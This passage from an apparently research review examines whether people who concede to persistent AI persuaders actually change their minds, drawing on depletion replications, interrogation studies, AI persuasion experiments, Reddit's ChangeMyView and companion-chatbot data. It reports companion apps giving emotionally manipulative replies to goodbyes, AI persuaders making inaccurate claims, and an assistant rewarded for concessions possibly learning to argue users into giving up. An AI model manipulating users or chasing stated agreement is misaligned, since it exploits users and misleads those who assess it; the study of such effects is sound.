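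Large replications have also cast doubt on depletion itself. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the published experiments and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. In 2016 a test Hagger led in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) found a non-significant effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. The most favourable of these tests, by Junhua Dang and colleagues (2021), found a small but significant effect of 0.10 in 12 laboratories.

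The replications used short laboratory tasks and didn't measure persuasion, so they don't show that people can argue all evening without tiring. But they make the two persuasion studies less convincing, because both relied on the same kind of brief exertion. The replications don't weaken Frenda's result in the same way, because losing a night's sleep impairs people whether or not self-control runs on a limited supply.

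Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed a rival explanation in 2012. They suggested that effort changes what people are willing to work on, so that they save their energy for things that matter to them. This fits exit concessions fairly well. By the sixth exchange, the user may still be able to defend the stone walls but no longer think it worth the trouble. The same user might argue for another hour if the assistant were wrong about their child's medicine.

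### When repetition persuades

Repeating an argument can also change people's minds. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had students hear the same persuasive message once, three times or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but fell again after five, while the students' objections fell and then rose. Cacioppo and Petty suggested that the first few repetitions help people take in the arguments, while further ones bore or annoy them and make them look for faults. In their later work, moderate repetition made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

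Repetition can also make a claim seem true without any argument. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible trivia statements, including false ones, as more likely to be true if they had come across them in earlier sessions. An assistant that repeats a mistake about boilers may therefore change what a user believes as well as what they say.

Persistence may therefore change some minds, at least at first. But the students in Cacioppo and Petty's experiment could disagree after hearing the message five times without having to hear it again. In a chat where disagreement brings another reply, users might concede more and more often even as they privately agree less.

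### How far custody resembles a chat

Unlike a user, who can close the window, a suspect in custody can't leave. Police may control when a suspect sleeps, makes a phone call or goes home, and in the United States they may lie about the evidence. The fatigue is often more severe, too. In a 2026 review summarised in Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole*, Krizan, Curran and Leo suggest benchmarks for courts that begin at 24 hours without sleep, or two days with only four hours' sleep a night. Few people are that tired when they discuss everyday matters such as their heating. Krizan and Curran say that researchers have yet to establish how much fatigue it takes to produce false admissions.

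Empty concessions might be more common in a chat than in an interrogation, because giving in during a chat has few consequences, while a false confession can lead to decades in prison. In a 1996 experiment by Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, 48% of students who were wrongly accused of crashing a computer signed a confession, even without false evidence against them. The figure rose to 94% when a supposed witness said she had seen them press the forbidden key. Some students came to believe they had caused the crash, so not all of the confessions were empty, but the students signed without being held overnight.

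The 16-hour average and the percentages from these experiments are therefore no basis for predicting how many chat users concede without meaning it. But an assistant rewarded only when users say they have changed their minds has much the same incentive as the interrogators Kassin and colleagues describe, who presume guilt and judge their success by whether they get a confession.

The history of policing in England and Wales suggests that limiting the pressure on suspects may not be enough while officers still aim to get confessions. From 1986 the law required police to record interviews and to allow detained suspects at least eight hours of continuous rest in any 24. Kassin and colleagues report that officers still sought confessions, often with tactics like those used in America. In 1992 a new national training programme taught them to seek accurate information instead, and later studies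 of recorded interviews found less confrontation. The new aim may explain only part of this change, because other things changed over the same years, including public attitudes after several notorious wrongful convictions.

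## Experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds

Researchers who study AI persuasion have asked tens of thousands of people to rate their beliefs before a conversation with an AI system and again, in private, afterwards. These experiments are the best evidence that talking to an AI system can change what people believe as well as what they say. They provide much less evidence about concessions people make without changing their minds, because few of the researchers compared the ratings with what people typed in the chat.

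### How the experiments work

Participants first rate a statement, such as "switching the heating off overnight saves gas", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then chat with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, and rate it again on a survey page outside the chat. A randomly chosen control group also rates the statement twice, but in between they either have no conversation or chat about something neutral.

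Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to the persuader, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The estimated effect is then 10 points, because the rating would have risen by 2 points anyway. People may answer differently the second time because the first question made them think, or because they move the slider carelessly. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations, the control group's two sets of opinions correlated at 0.94, so people who hadn't talked to the AI answered very consistently.

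A private rating removes the two main motives for empty concessions, politeness and the wish to end the conversation, because the persuader never sees the rating and the conversation is already over. The user in the heating conversation could type "I guess you're right" and then move the slider from 20 to 25. In several of these experiments, participants could also leave after two turns, so they had little need to concede to get away.

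Other motives can still affect the rating. The researchers will see it, and a participant who has just sat through an argument can guess what result the researchers hope for. When participants change their answers to suit what they think a study is about, psychologists call this a demand effect. People may also want to look consistent, which could lead someone who typed "fair point" to raise their rating to match, or someone who remembers answering 20 a quarter of an hour earlier to stay close to that number. A rating taken a minute after the chat also can't show what the person will think a month later.

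### Conversations compared with written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. Conversations with GPT-4o moved ratings 41% further than a message written by the same model, a difference of about 2.9 points on the scale. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%, or about 3.6 points. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, although participants needed only two turns to be paid.

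The result may not show that persistence works, because a conversation differs from a short message in more than its length. In a conversation, the AI can answer a person's particular objection, and it usually presents more facts. The facts seem to matter a good deal. Telling the AI to rely on information produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

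A much smaller experiment found no advantage for conversation. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 200 people in Israel discuss five policy questions on Telegram with a person or an AI system, or read a paragraph on each question from one or the other. Participants decided when they had covered everything. They changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after chatting with the AI and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. Statistical tests favoured the hypothesis that the format made no difference. But each group had only 50 people, and yes-or-no answers don't show when someone becomes slightly less sure, so the study could easily have missed a difference of three percentage points. The researchers also assigned the AI's opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start.

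The 2025 experiments also tested something close to a belief-revision score based on private ratings. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-source models. A developer who wants to reward persuasion can therefore use private ratings instead of what people say at the end of a conversation, as long as paid participants are willing to complete the surveys.

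However, rewarding real changes of mind doesn't ensure that the changes are for the better. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability that had correct answers, discuss each one with an AI for up to five minutes, and answer again. When people weren't told the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them in 21% of cases, and the one that had always been right in 67%.

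### More turns or more words

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. The first three used ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their assigned proposal, talked by text for two to ten turns with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

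Ordinary online workers moved ratings by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved them by 6.9 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems averaged about 14 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

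Another group of persuaders had qualified through a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed over 9,475 conversations and advanced according to how much they changed private ratings. The winners later moved ratings by 7.2 points, 2.5 points more than workers who hadn't qualified. The winners also had more practice and better pay, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching. A computer tool showed them transcripts of their own conversations, how far each one had moved the other person's rating, and what the AI would have said in their place. Until then, they could judge their success only from what the other person typed. The coaching improved their results by one point, which could be due to chance.

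The table compares the coached debaters with the ordinary AI and with the one that had to write at human speed and length.

| Persuader | Average turns | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | 59 | 110 | 9.7 points |
| Slowed AI | 6.4 | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 points |
| Ordinary AI | 6.5 | 294 | under 1 | about 13.8 points |

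The number of turns doesn't explain the gap between the two AIs. The slowed AI also kept people talking for longer than the debaters did but was no more persuasive, which is some evidence that extra turns weren't wearing people down. Its arguments may have been worse than the debaters', though, which could have hidden an effect of fatigue. This is hard to rule out because the researchers let participants choose when to stop rather than controlling the number of turns.

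Length can also be measured in words. Multiplying the averages gives about 1,900 words from the ordinary AI in a typical conversation, 350 from the slowed AI and 280 from a coached debater. So the comparison doesn't settle whether a lot of text weakens resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies may have given people less chance to think of objections.

Any fatigue the ordinary AI caused did not seem to bother its readers, who enjoyed the conversation more than those who got the slowed version, by about six points on a 100-point scale. The gap was nearly twice as large in ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people felt they had learned. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted how far people's views shifted. Inaccurate claims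 were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which claims were inaccurate.

People who left early could have distorted the comparison, just as they could distort a score based on transcripts. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants who had found a partner never gave a second rating. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out when their partner was an AI. The AI still did better when the researchers allowed for the possibility that this difference had inflated its results.

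### Giving real money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

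As with donations between people, a gift doesn't show what the giver believed. Participants also said that the AI had done more than the canvassers to get them to make a specific plan and to lead them step by step into a commitment, so some may have given because they felt obliged to. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a simpler possible explanation for the ratings, that people who were convinced rated the AI highly on everything.

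About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

### Why fading doesn't prove insincerity

The effects on ratings also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, about two-thirds of the participants (2,782 people) rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't originally planned this follow-up.

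The drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 could have happened whether or not most people meant their second rating. All 12.9 points may have been sincere, and people may then have forgotten the arguments, as students forget what they learned for an exam, or heard better ones from the other side, until about 15% of the change was left. Or only 1.9 points may have been sincere, and permanent, while the other 11 were a courtesy to the researchers.

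How quickly the effect fades offers a hint about which account is closer. If people inflate a rating to please researchers straight after a chat, most of that inflation should disappear by the next survey, and the remaining effect should hold steady. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, typically after ten months. The further drop suggests that opinion changes kept fading after any effect of politeness had gone. But the two figures come from different models and issues, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

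How much the effect fades also varies by topic. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) included 47 people whom a chatbot encouraged to be more lenient. Their average rating of immorality fell from 7.49 to 7.10 straight after the chat, and was 6.97 at a follow-up up to two weeks later. Humouring the researchers could fully explain these ratings only if people were still doing it at the follow-up.

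### Pleasing the researcher

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to tell researchers what they want to hear can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that lasted, since few people would remember where they had set a slider the previous winter. But the 11 points that disappeared could still include a demand effect.

Many researchers try to prevent demand effects by hiding what a study is for. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) avoided drawing attention to the way its chatbots framed their arguments. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one view of social media, then asked them what they thought the study was about. Most guessed that it was about opinions on social media or the use of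 writing assistants, and most hadn't noticed that the suggestions were slanted. This suggests that demand effects are less of a concern when an assistant only completes sentences, but a study's purpose is much harder to hide when a chatbot openly argues for a policy.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements is easier to rule out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults whether they supported a policy, whether it would have good consequences and whether it would be a bad idea. After a chat with a persuasive AI, average support rose from 47 to 59, while agreement that the policy would be a bad idea fell from 47 to 36. Habitual agreement would have raised both figures.

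Their experiment also provides indirect evidence about demand effects. Ratings rose by 12.6 points in a group that received no notice about the chatbot and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a label identifying it as AI. They rose by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label, the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for and part of its instructions.

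The third group moved half as far, even though it had the clearest idea of what result the researchers expected. It should have moved furthest if people were mainly trying to produce that result, so this counts against a simple demand effect. However, the notice may have persuaded people that the researchers admired resistance. Some may also have changed their minds but been unwilling to admit it after such a plain warning, in which case the private rating would understate the change. To test for a demand effect directly, researchers could tell some randomly chosen participants that the study is expected to raise ratings, and tell others that it is expected to lower them. No study of AI persuasion seems to have done this.

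People who saw the warning also sent slightly more messages once they were free to leave, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0 in the group without a notice. They reported arguing back more in their heads, so a longer conversation can be a sign that the persuasion isn't working. Hardly anyone in any group was angry, with average anger scores between 1.7 and 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Exasperation therefore probably wasn't why these people raised their ratings, but too few of them were exasperated for the experiment to show how exasperated people behave.

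### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade users who hadn't agreed to a debate. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

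Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers translate these shifts into 1 and 21 percentage points of support in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month.

Much of the difference came from how little persuasion the first group received. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When it came up, the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The assistant also showed almost no persistence, because its instructions allowed it to raise the subject only once per conversation and to skip it if no opening arose.

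The timing of the questions probably mattered too. People who had the open conversation answered the same three questions immediately before and after it, which makes a demand effect more likely. They were also far more likely than people who had a neutral chat to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Most users in the hidden-persuasion group had last seen an argument about basic income days or weeks before the final survey, if at all. Among users whose conversations gave an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. These users may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with a change of view that fades quickly.

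The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In a practice run on a different subject, the assistant presented social media favourably to people paid to discuss it. That effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks.

Although the assistant was restrained, its users were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it than people with the unmodified version. An assistant that kept arguing might lose users before they became tired enough to concede.

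### What people think while they are still talking

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when a view changed. Moore and colleagues collected ratings after every message, which can show this, but having to state their confidence each time may lead participants to think harder about the arguments than they otherwise would, or to try to keep their numbers consistent.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes a Japanese experiment in which 480 people talked with an AI system about eating more healthily. After the conversation, the software took them back through it and asked, for each message they had written, whether they "had accepted the persuasion" when they wrote it. This is very close to the study of concessions that would follow from Stokoe's suggestion about marking up transcripts, except that the participants rated every message and the researchers didn't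 single out the ones that granted a point.

In some groups, a second AI system joined the conversation as a fellow target of persuasion, raised doubts, and then gave in during the third turn. Participants' acceptance jumped at that moment. The jump recovered some of the acceptance that the companion's earlier doubts had held back, but it didn't guarantee a larger change by the end. The companion's giving in went with a large shift in how people wanted to eat if they had talked casually with it beforehand. Without the casual talk, the shift was slightly smaller than among people who had no companion, though that difference could be chance.

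People gave these ratings from memory, when they already knew how the conversation had ended. The measure of overall change is also flawed, because the survey asked how often people usually ate three meals a day before the chat, and how often they would like to afterwards. Many people would score better on the second question without any persuasion. The comparison between groups is still fair, because everyone answered the same two questions.

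### What people said and how they rated

An experiment by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, comes closest to comparing people's words with their private ratings. Its 266 American participants either debated subjects such as compulsory community service with a chatbot that took the opposite side, or just read a statement of the opposing view. Those who debated had to chat for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages.

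Private ratings shifted by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after a standard chat and 0.93 after a chat with a bot that knew something about the participant. The average was 0.75 among people who had only read the statement, and the differences could be due to chance. Yet a language model that compared each message with the participant's previous one detected a lot of movement in their stated views, especially early on. The researchers concluded that people were flexible during the conversation even when they ended up where they had started. Scoring the transcripts turn by turn would therefore have recorded changes of mind that had disappeared by the final rating.

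Some of that movement may have been concessions that people didn't mean. Some was movement away from the chatbot's position, which the language model also counted, and some people may have sincerely wavered before returning to their first view. Human reviewers agreed with 90% of the model's labels, which shows that the labels usually matched how people interpreted the messages, but not whether participants meant what they wrote.

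The researchers also looked separately at the 73 participants whose ratings changed after a chat. When the chatbot used a logical argument, the language model detected a change of stance in the next message about 50% of the time, but participants rated only 34% of those arguments persuasive. For probing questions, the figures were 45% and 31%. Participants may have conceded to arguments they didn't find persuasive, or they may not have bothered to rate every message. Conversely, one participant rated a reply persuasive but ended up more firmly attached to their original view.

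In this experiment, the chatbot made most of the concessions. It was instructed to oppose the participant, but its stated position moved towards theirs by an average of 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalised one. The results therefore provide little evidence about what people do when an assistant never gives way.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports changes of opinion in 59% of conversations with a chatbot that always disagreed and 31% of those with a balanced one, based on the chat logs of 83 people. The chatbot that always disagreed may have changed more minds. But the logs contain only what people typed, and a chatbot that contradicts everything also gives people more reason to say something agreeable and stop.

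No study seems to have compared concessions with private ratings person by person, or to have randomly assigned the length of a persuasive AI conversation and measured the effect on private ratings. Some studies come close to the experiment on length. Moore and colleagues fixed some conversations at four turns and let others run from two to ten, but the longer ones were about subjects that participants had chosen themselves. *Talk2AI* (2026) brought people back for four sessions and randomly assigned them to one of four AI models. It would have been well suited to varying the number of turns, but every session lasted ten. Its chatbots were also told to "never allow the user to change the subject", which removed the way out that families at the dinner table used most.

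Hackenburg and colleagues already have the material to compare people's words with their ratings. Each of their nearly 19,000 conversations ends with a private rating or a donation decision. Someone with access could pick out the concessions and check whether people who conceded and left at once had moved their ratings less than people who conceded and went on talking. Outsiders can't do this, because the researchers have published only 24 transcripts. The rest often contain personal information, and conversations labelled with how well they worked could help someone train a more persuasive system.

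## Records of online arguments and chatbot use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay people to take part. Online, people choose what to argue about and can leave when they like. Forums and chatbot services keep records of these conversations, which show how people behave when nobody has set them a task. The records almost never include a private rating of what the person believed.

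### Long arguments on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Posters must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters and reply to their challengers. If a reply changes their view, they answer it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explain how and why it did. A program confirms the delta and adds it to a public leaderboard.

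Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 18,000 discussions from the first two and a half years of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum in *Winning Arguments*. Posters there ask strangers to change their minds and award a "delta" to a reply that does so, yet about 70% of the busier discussions ended without one.

The researchers also counted how often a challenger replied in a one-to-one exchange with the poster. A little back-and-forth was associated with a better chance of a delta, but the chance fell sharply as replies continued. Challengers who replied five times succeeded about once in 3,000 exchanges, and none of the 129 who replied six times or more succeeded. Tan and colleagues suggest that so much engagement may be a sign of "futile insistence".

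Deltas almost disappeared in long exchanges on the forum, though they should have become more common if posters gave them to get rid of people. In the invented figures for the heating assistant, by contrast, fatigue made concessions more likely by the sixth turn. One reason may be that a tired poster on a forum can easily stop replying, whereas giving a delta requires an explanation.

People also choose how long to keep arguing, so a poster who is still answering after four rounds may be unusually stubborn or may enjoy arguing. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims. If the success rate describes about 3,000 exchanges with exactly five replies, it is also strange that only 129 went further. The data may be missing the ends of longer exchanges, along with any deltas given there.

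Longer replies were more likely to earn a delta, although longer exchanges were not. Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similarly worded opening replies to the same post, only one of which had led to a delta. Using word count alone, they could identify the successful reply about 60% of the time. Longer replies may contain better explanations, but posters might also feel that they owe a stranger something for the effort of writing a long reply.

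### Challengers who give ground

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied 3,051 discussions from the same collection. The researchers used a language model to label replies for ten strategies, then tested which strategies predicted a delta. Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the strongest positive predictor (coefficient +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Deflection (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) predicted fewer deltas.

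The challengers, not the posters, made these concessions. *Change My View*, a shorter version of the study also by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, describes a poster who thought a well-paid, unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one that paid less. One challenger began by criticizing the poster's thinking. Another agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that enjoyment matters more beyond that point. The second challenger received a delta.

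The researchers' explanation is that conceding a point brings the two sides' background assumptions closer together, so that they interpret the evidence in a more similar way. Suppose two people, A and B, disagree about a claim $P$ because they disagree about an assumption $M$. After both see the evidence $E$, the gap between them is

$$|\Pr\nolimits_A(P \mid E) - \Pr\nolimits_B(P \mid E)| = |\delta| \cdot |\Pr\nolimits_A(M \mid E) - \Pr\nolimits_B(M \mid E)|$$

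where $\delta$ is how much more likely $P$ is if $M$ is true than if it is false. Let $P$ be the claim that switching the heating off overnight saves gas, and $M$ the assumption that stone houses behave like other houses. If $\delta$ is 0.6, and a heating engineer is 90% sure of $M$ while the user is only 40% sure, they differ by 30 percentage points about the gas. If they can narrow their disagreement about stone walls to 10 points, they will differ by only six.

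On this account the poster's belief really changes, but a poster who has just received a concession may simply feel obliged to concede something in return. Freeborn and colleagues say they can't rule out politeness, though they argue that if it were the cause, appeals to the challenger's credibility would also work, and those had no clear effect. This argument is weak, because mentioning one's expertise isn't especially polite. They also had not yet controlled for the topic, the length of the reply or its place in the discussion.

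Freeborn and colleagues had language models read part of each discussion and forecast whether the poster would award a delta, which announces a change of mind. The forecasts scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, even after the researchers adjusted them. The models were therefore poor at predicting whether a poster would announce a change of mind, which should be easier than predicting whether the poster had actually changed it.

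### What a delta shows

A delta is better evidence of a changed mind than "fair point", because the poster has to explain what changed, but it is still a public courtesy. Posters have said they are open to persuasion, so they could look stubborn if they refused every challenger, and a delta is the forum's usual way to reward a stranger's effort. Nobody asks posters in private whether they meant the concession.

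A delta also doesn't show how far a view moved. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish abandoning a view, modifying it, and acknowledging good points without fully changing one's mind, but a delta could follow any of these. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks language models to predict deltas and tells them to count "a total shift or a substantial adjustment". A poster who accepts one important exception could therefore count the same as one who switches sides. Deltas also miss people who change their minds a week later or don't want to admit it.

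### Goodbyes to chatbots

An exit concession is one way to end a conversation politely, so it helps to know how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "goodbye" and "gtg".

| Source of conversations | Conversations | With a farewell |
|---|---|---|
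| Cleverbot, an early chatbot | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a wellness companion | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| An earlier study of loneliness | 2,198 | 11.8% |

About three-quarters to nine-tenths of the conversations contained none of the 60 farewell expressions on the list. Farewells were more common in conversations with more messages, and appeared in more than half of the most engaged ones. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. But they counted a farewell anywhere in the conversation, so longer conversations also gave people more chances to use one.

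The researchers then tested how companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, the sixth app, produced none. The manipulative replies most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others appealed to guilt, hinted at something interesting to come, or described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

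Manipulative replies to a farewell kept people talking in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a chatbot companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a neutral goodbye in return stayed 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told there was one more thing to say before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain this effect, and anger helped explain why people answered the manipulative replies in general. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain either result.

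In 250 conversations, people wrote again after a companion chatbot sent a manipulative reply. About 43% of them responded politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough". People can evidently be kind to software while trying to end the conversation. The figures exclude everyone who left without replying, and because the participants were in a paid study, some of their politeness may have been meant for the researchers.

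Another experiment randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The longer chat made no significant difference to how long they stayed afterwards, whether the reply to their goodbye was neutral or promised something more. These chats were friendly, though, and ten extra minutes of arguing might make people more eager to leave.

A companion app makes money when people stay, while an assistant rewarded when users concede gains nothing by prolonging the conversation after they do. It might learn to answer "I have to go" with another argument, and "you're right, I have to go" with a friendly goodbye. Users could then learn that conceding is the quickest polite way to leave. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test replies to concessions, so this is only a possibility.

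### Whether people are polite to computers

Researchers asked whether people are polite to machines long before companion apps existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea that computers are social actors to 1994 work by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there.

In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had 30 people work with a computer and then rate its performance on the same computer, on an identical one in another place, or on paper. The last two options were close to private ratings. People who answered on the same computer rated it higher, and their ratings varied less. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result. Each group contained only about ten people, but studying concessions requires this comparison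 between what people say directly to the computer they worked with and what they say about it elsewhere.

Later results have been mixed. Laura Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2009 that people rated an animated character as more competent when it asked for the rating itself. But Mikael Goldstein and colleagues found no such politeness towards handheld computers in 2002, and Evelien Heyselaar did not find the effect when repeating the original experiment with desktop computers in 2023. Heyselaar suggested that people may treat technology as human only while it is new. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and hold much better conversations, so neither the original result nor the failed replication settles how people treat them.

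In a late 2024 survey by the publisher Future, about two-thirds of American AI users said they were polite to chatbots. But someone who says "please" to a chatbot out of habit might still never concede an argument to it, because conceding means giving up a position.

Studies of real conversations suggest that people are polite to chatbots unevenly. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, analysed conversations from a free chatbot service between April and August 2023. Users rarely thanked the chatbot in their first message, but did so more often by the second and again by the fourth, and thanks typically came in the last message. Schneider and colleagues suspect that fluent replies lead people to start treating the chatbot more like a person. A simpler explanation is that people have nothing to thank it for until it has answered.

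*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites two studies that suggest the opposite. Lazebnik and colleagues reported in 2025 that politeness declines faster during conversations with AI than during conversations between people. Lumer and Buschmeier found in 2023 that people soften what they say to human partners but are more direct with AI. If courtesy fades while fatigue grows, polite concessions should be most common early in a conversation and concessions made to end it should be most common later, so a fall in the first kind could hide a rise in the second.

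Unlike a person, a chatbot answers every closing remark. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used in thanking AI, points out that a final "thank you" makes the model process the message and generate another reply. Even a polite user therefore has to leave a message unanswered to end the conversation.

### Agreement in the transcripts

Concessions are harder to count than thanks and goodbyes, and the words people use to agree can depend on more than the argument they are answering. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, for example, 83 participants first talked to a chatbot that opposed them, agreed with them or gave both sides. They then discussed the same question with a person who worked for the researchers. This person always disagreed with them at first and argued from a fixed script.

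Coders counted phrases such as "You make a good point" as agreement. Participants who had talked to the agreeable chatbot agreed in 49% of coded exchanges, while those who had talked to the opposing chatbot agreed in 31%. The first group may have picked up a habit of agreeing, or the opposing chatbot may have given the other group better counterarguments. The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks because the researchers' test treated each exchange as independent, although each participant supplied about six.

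The discussion with the person ended only when the two sides agreed, so anyone who wanted to finish had a reason to concede. The coders had no private ratings to show who had conceded for that reason.

In the chatbot stage, a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said still gave a different stance when it asked again. About the same share changed their stance after talking with a balanced chatbot. Some of these changes may have reflected uncertainty about how to answer the question. Counting every change as the result of an opposing argument would overstate the chatbot's effect.

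Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between people. They measured how closely each message resembled the one before it in vocabulary, style, emotional tone and markers of rapport, such as words of affirmation. Messages tended to become less alike when the AI hedged and softened its language, but more alike when people did the same with each other. The measure doesn't capture agreement with a claim, since a user who types "no, a warm house does not lose heat faster" rejects the assistant's argument while repeating most of its words.

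None of these studies of transcripts measures sincerity.

### Saying they would change

One field experiment compared what people told a chatbot with what they did afterwards. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed their abusive comments. The 893 participants were unpaid. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to have no conversation, and measured how abusive everyone's comments were over the following month.

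The conversations had no statistically significant effect on how people behaved, although many sounded successful. In 21% of the conversations, users reflected on their behaviour, and some promised to do better or thanked the chatbot. One intended to "spread less toxicity online". Users who had reflected improved no more than those who had not.

With a redesigned chatbot that had a more casual tone and focused less on the removed comment, 34% of conversations were reflective, compared with 12% for the original. The redesign also came with a vaguer invitation, which 9% of people accepted, compared with 20% for the original, so the people who accepted the new one may have been easier to talk to from the start. A score based on the transcripts would have strongly favoured the redesign, but neither version measurably improved behaviour.

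Foote and colleagues suggest that some people may have wanted to look good to the researchers or the chatbot. Others may have meant what they said but found the habit hard to break, or been abusive so rarely that there was little to improve. An abusive comment the next week doesn't prove that the earlier regret was insincere.

### When leaving is free

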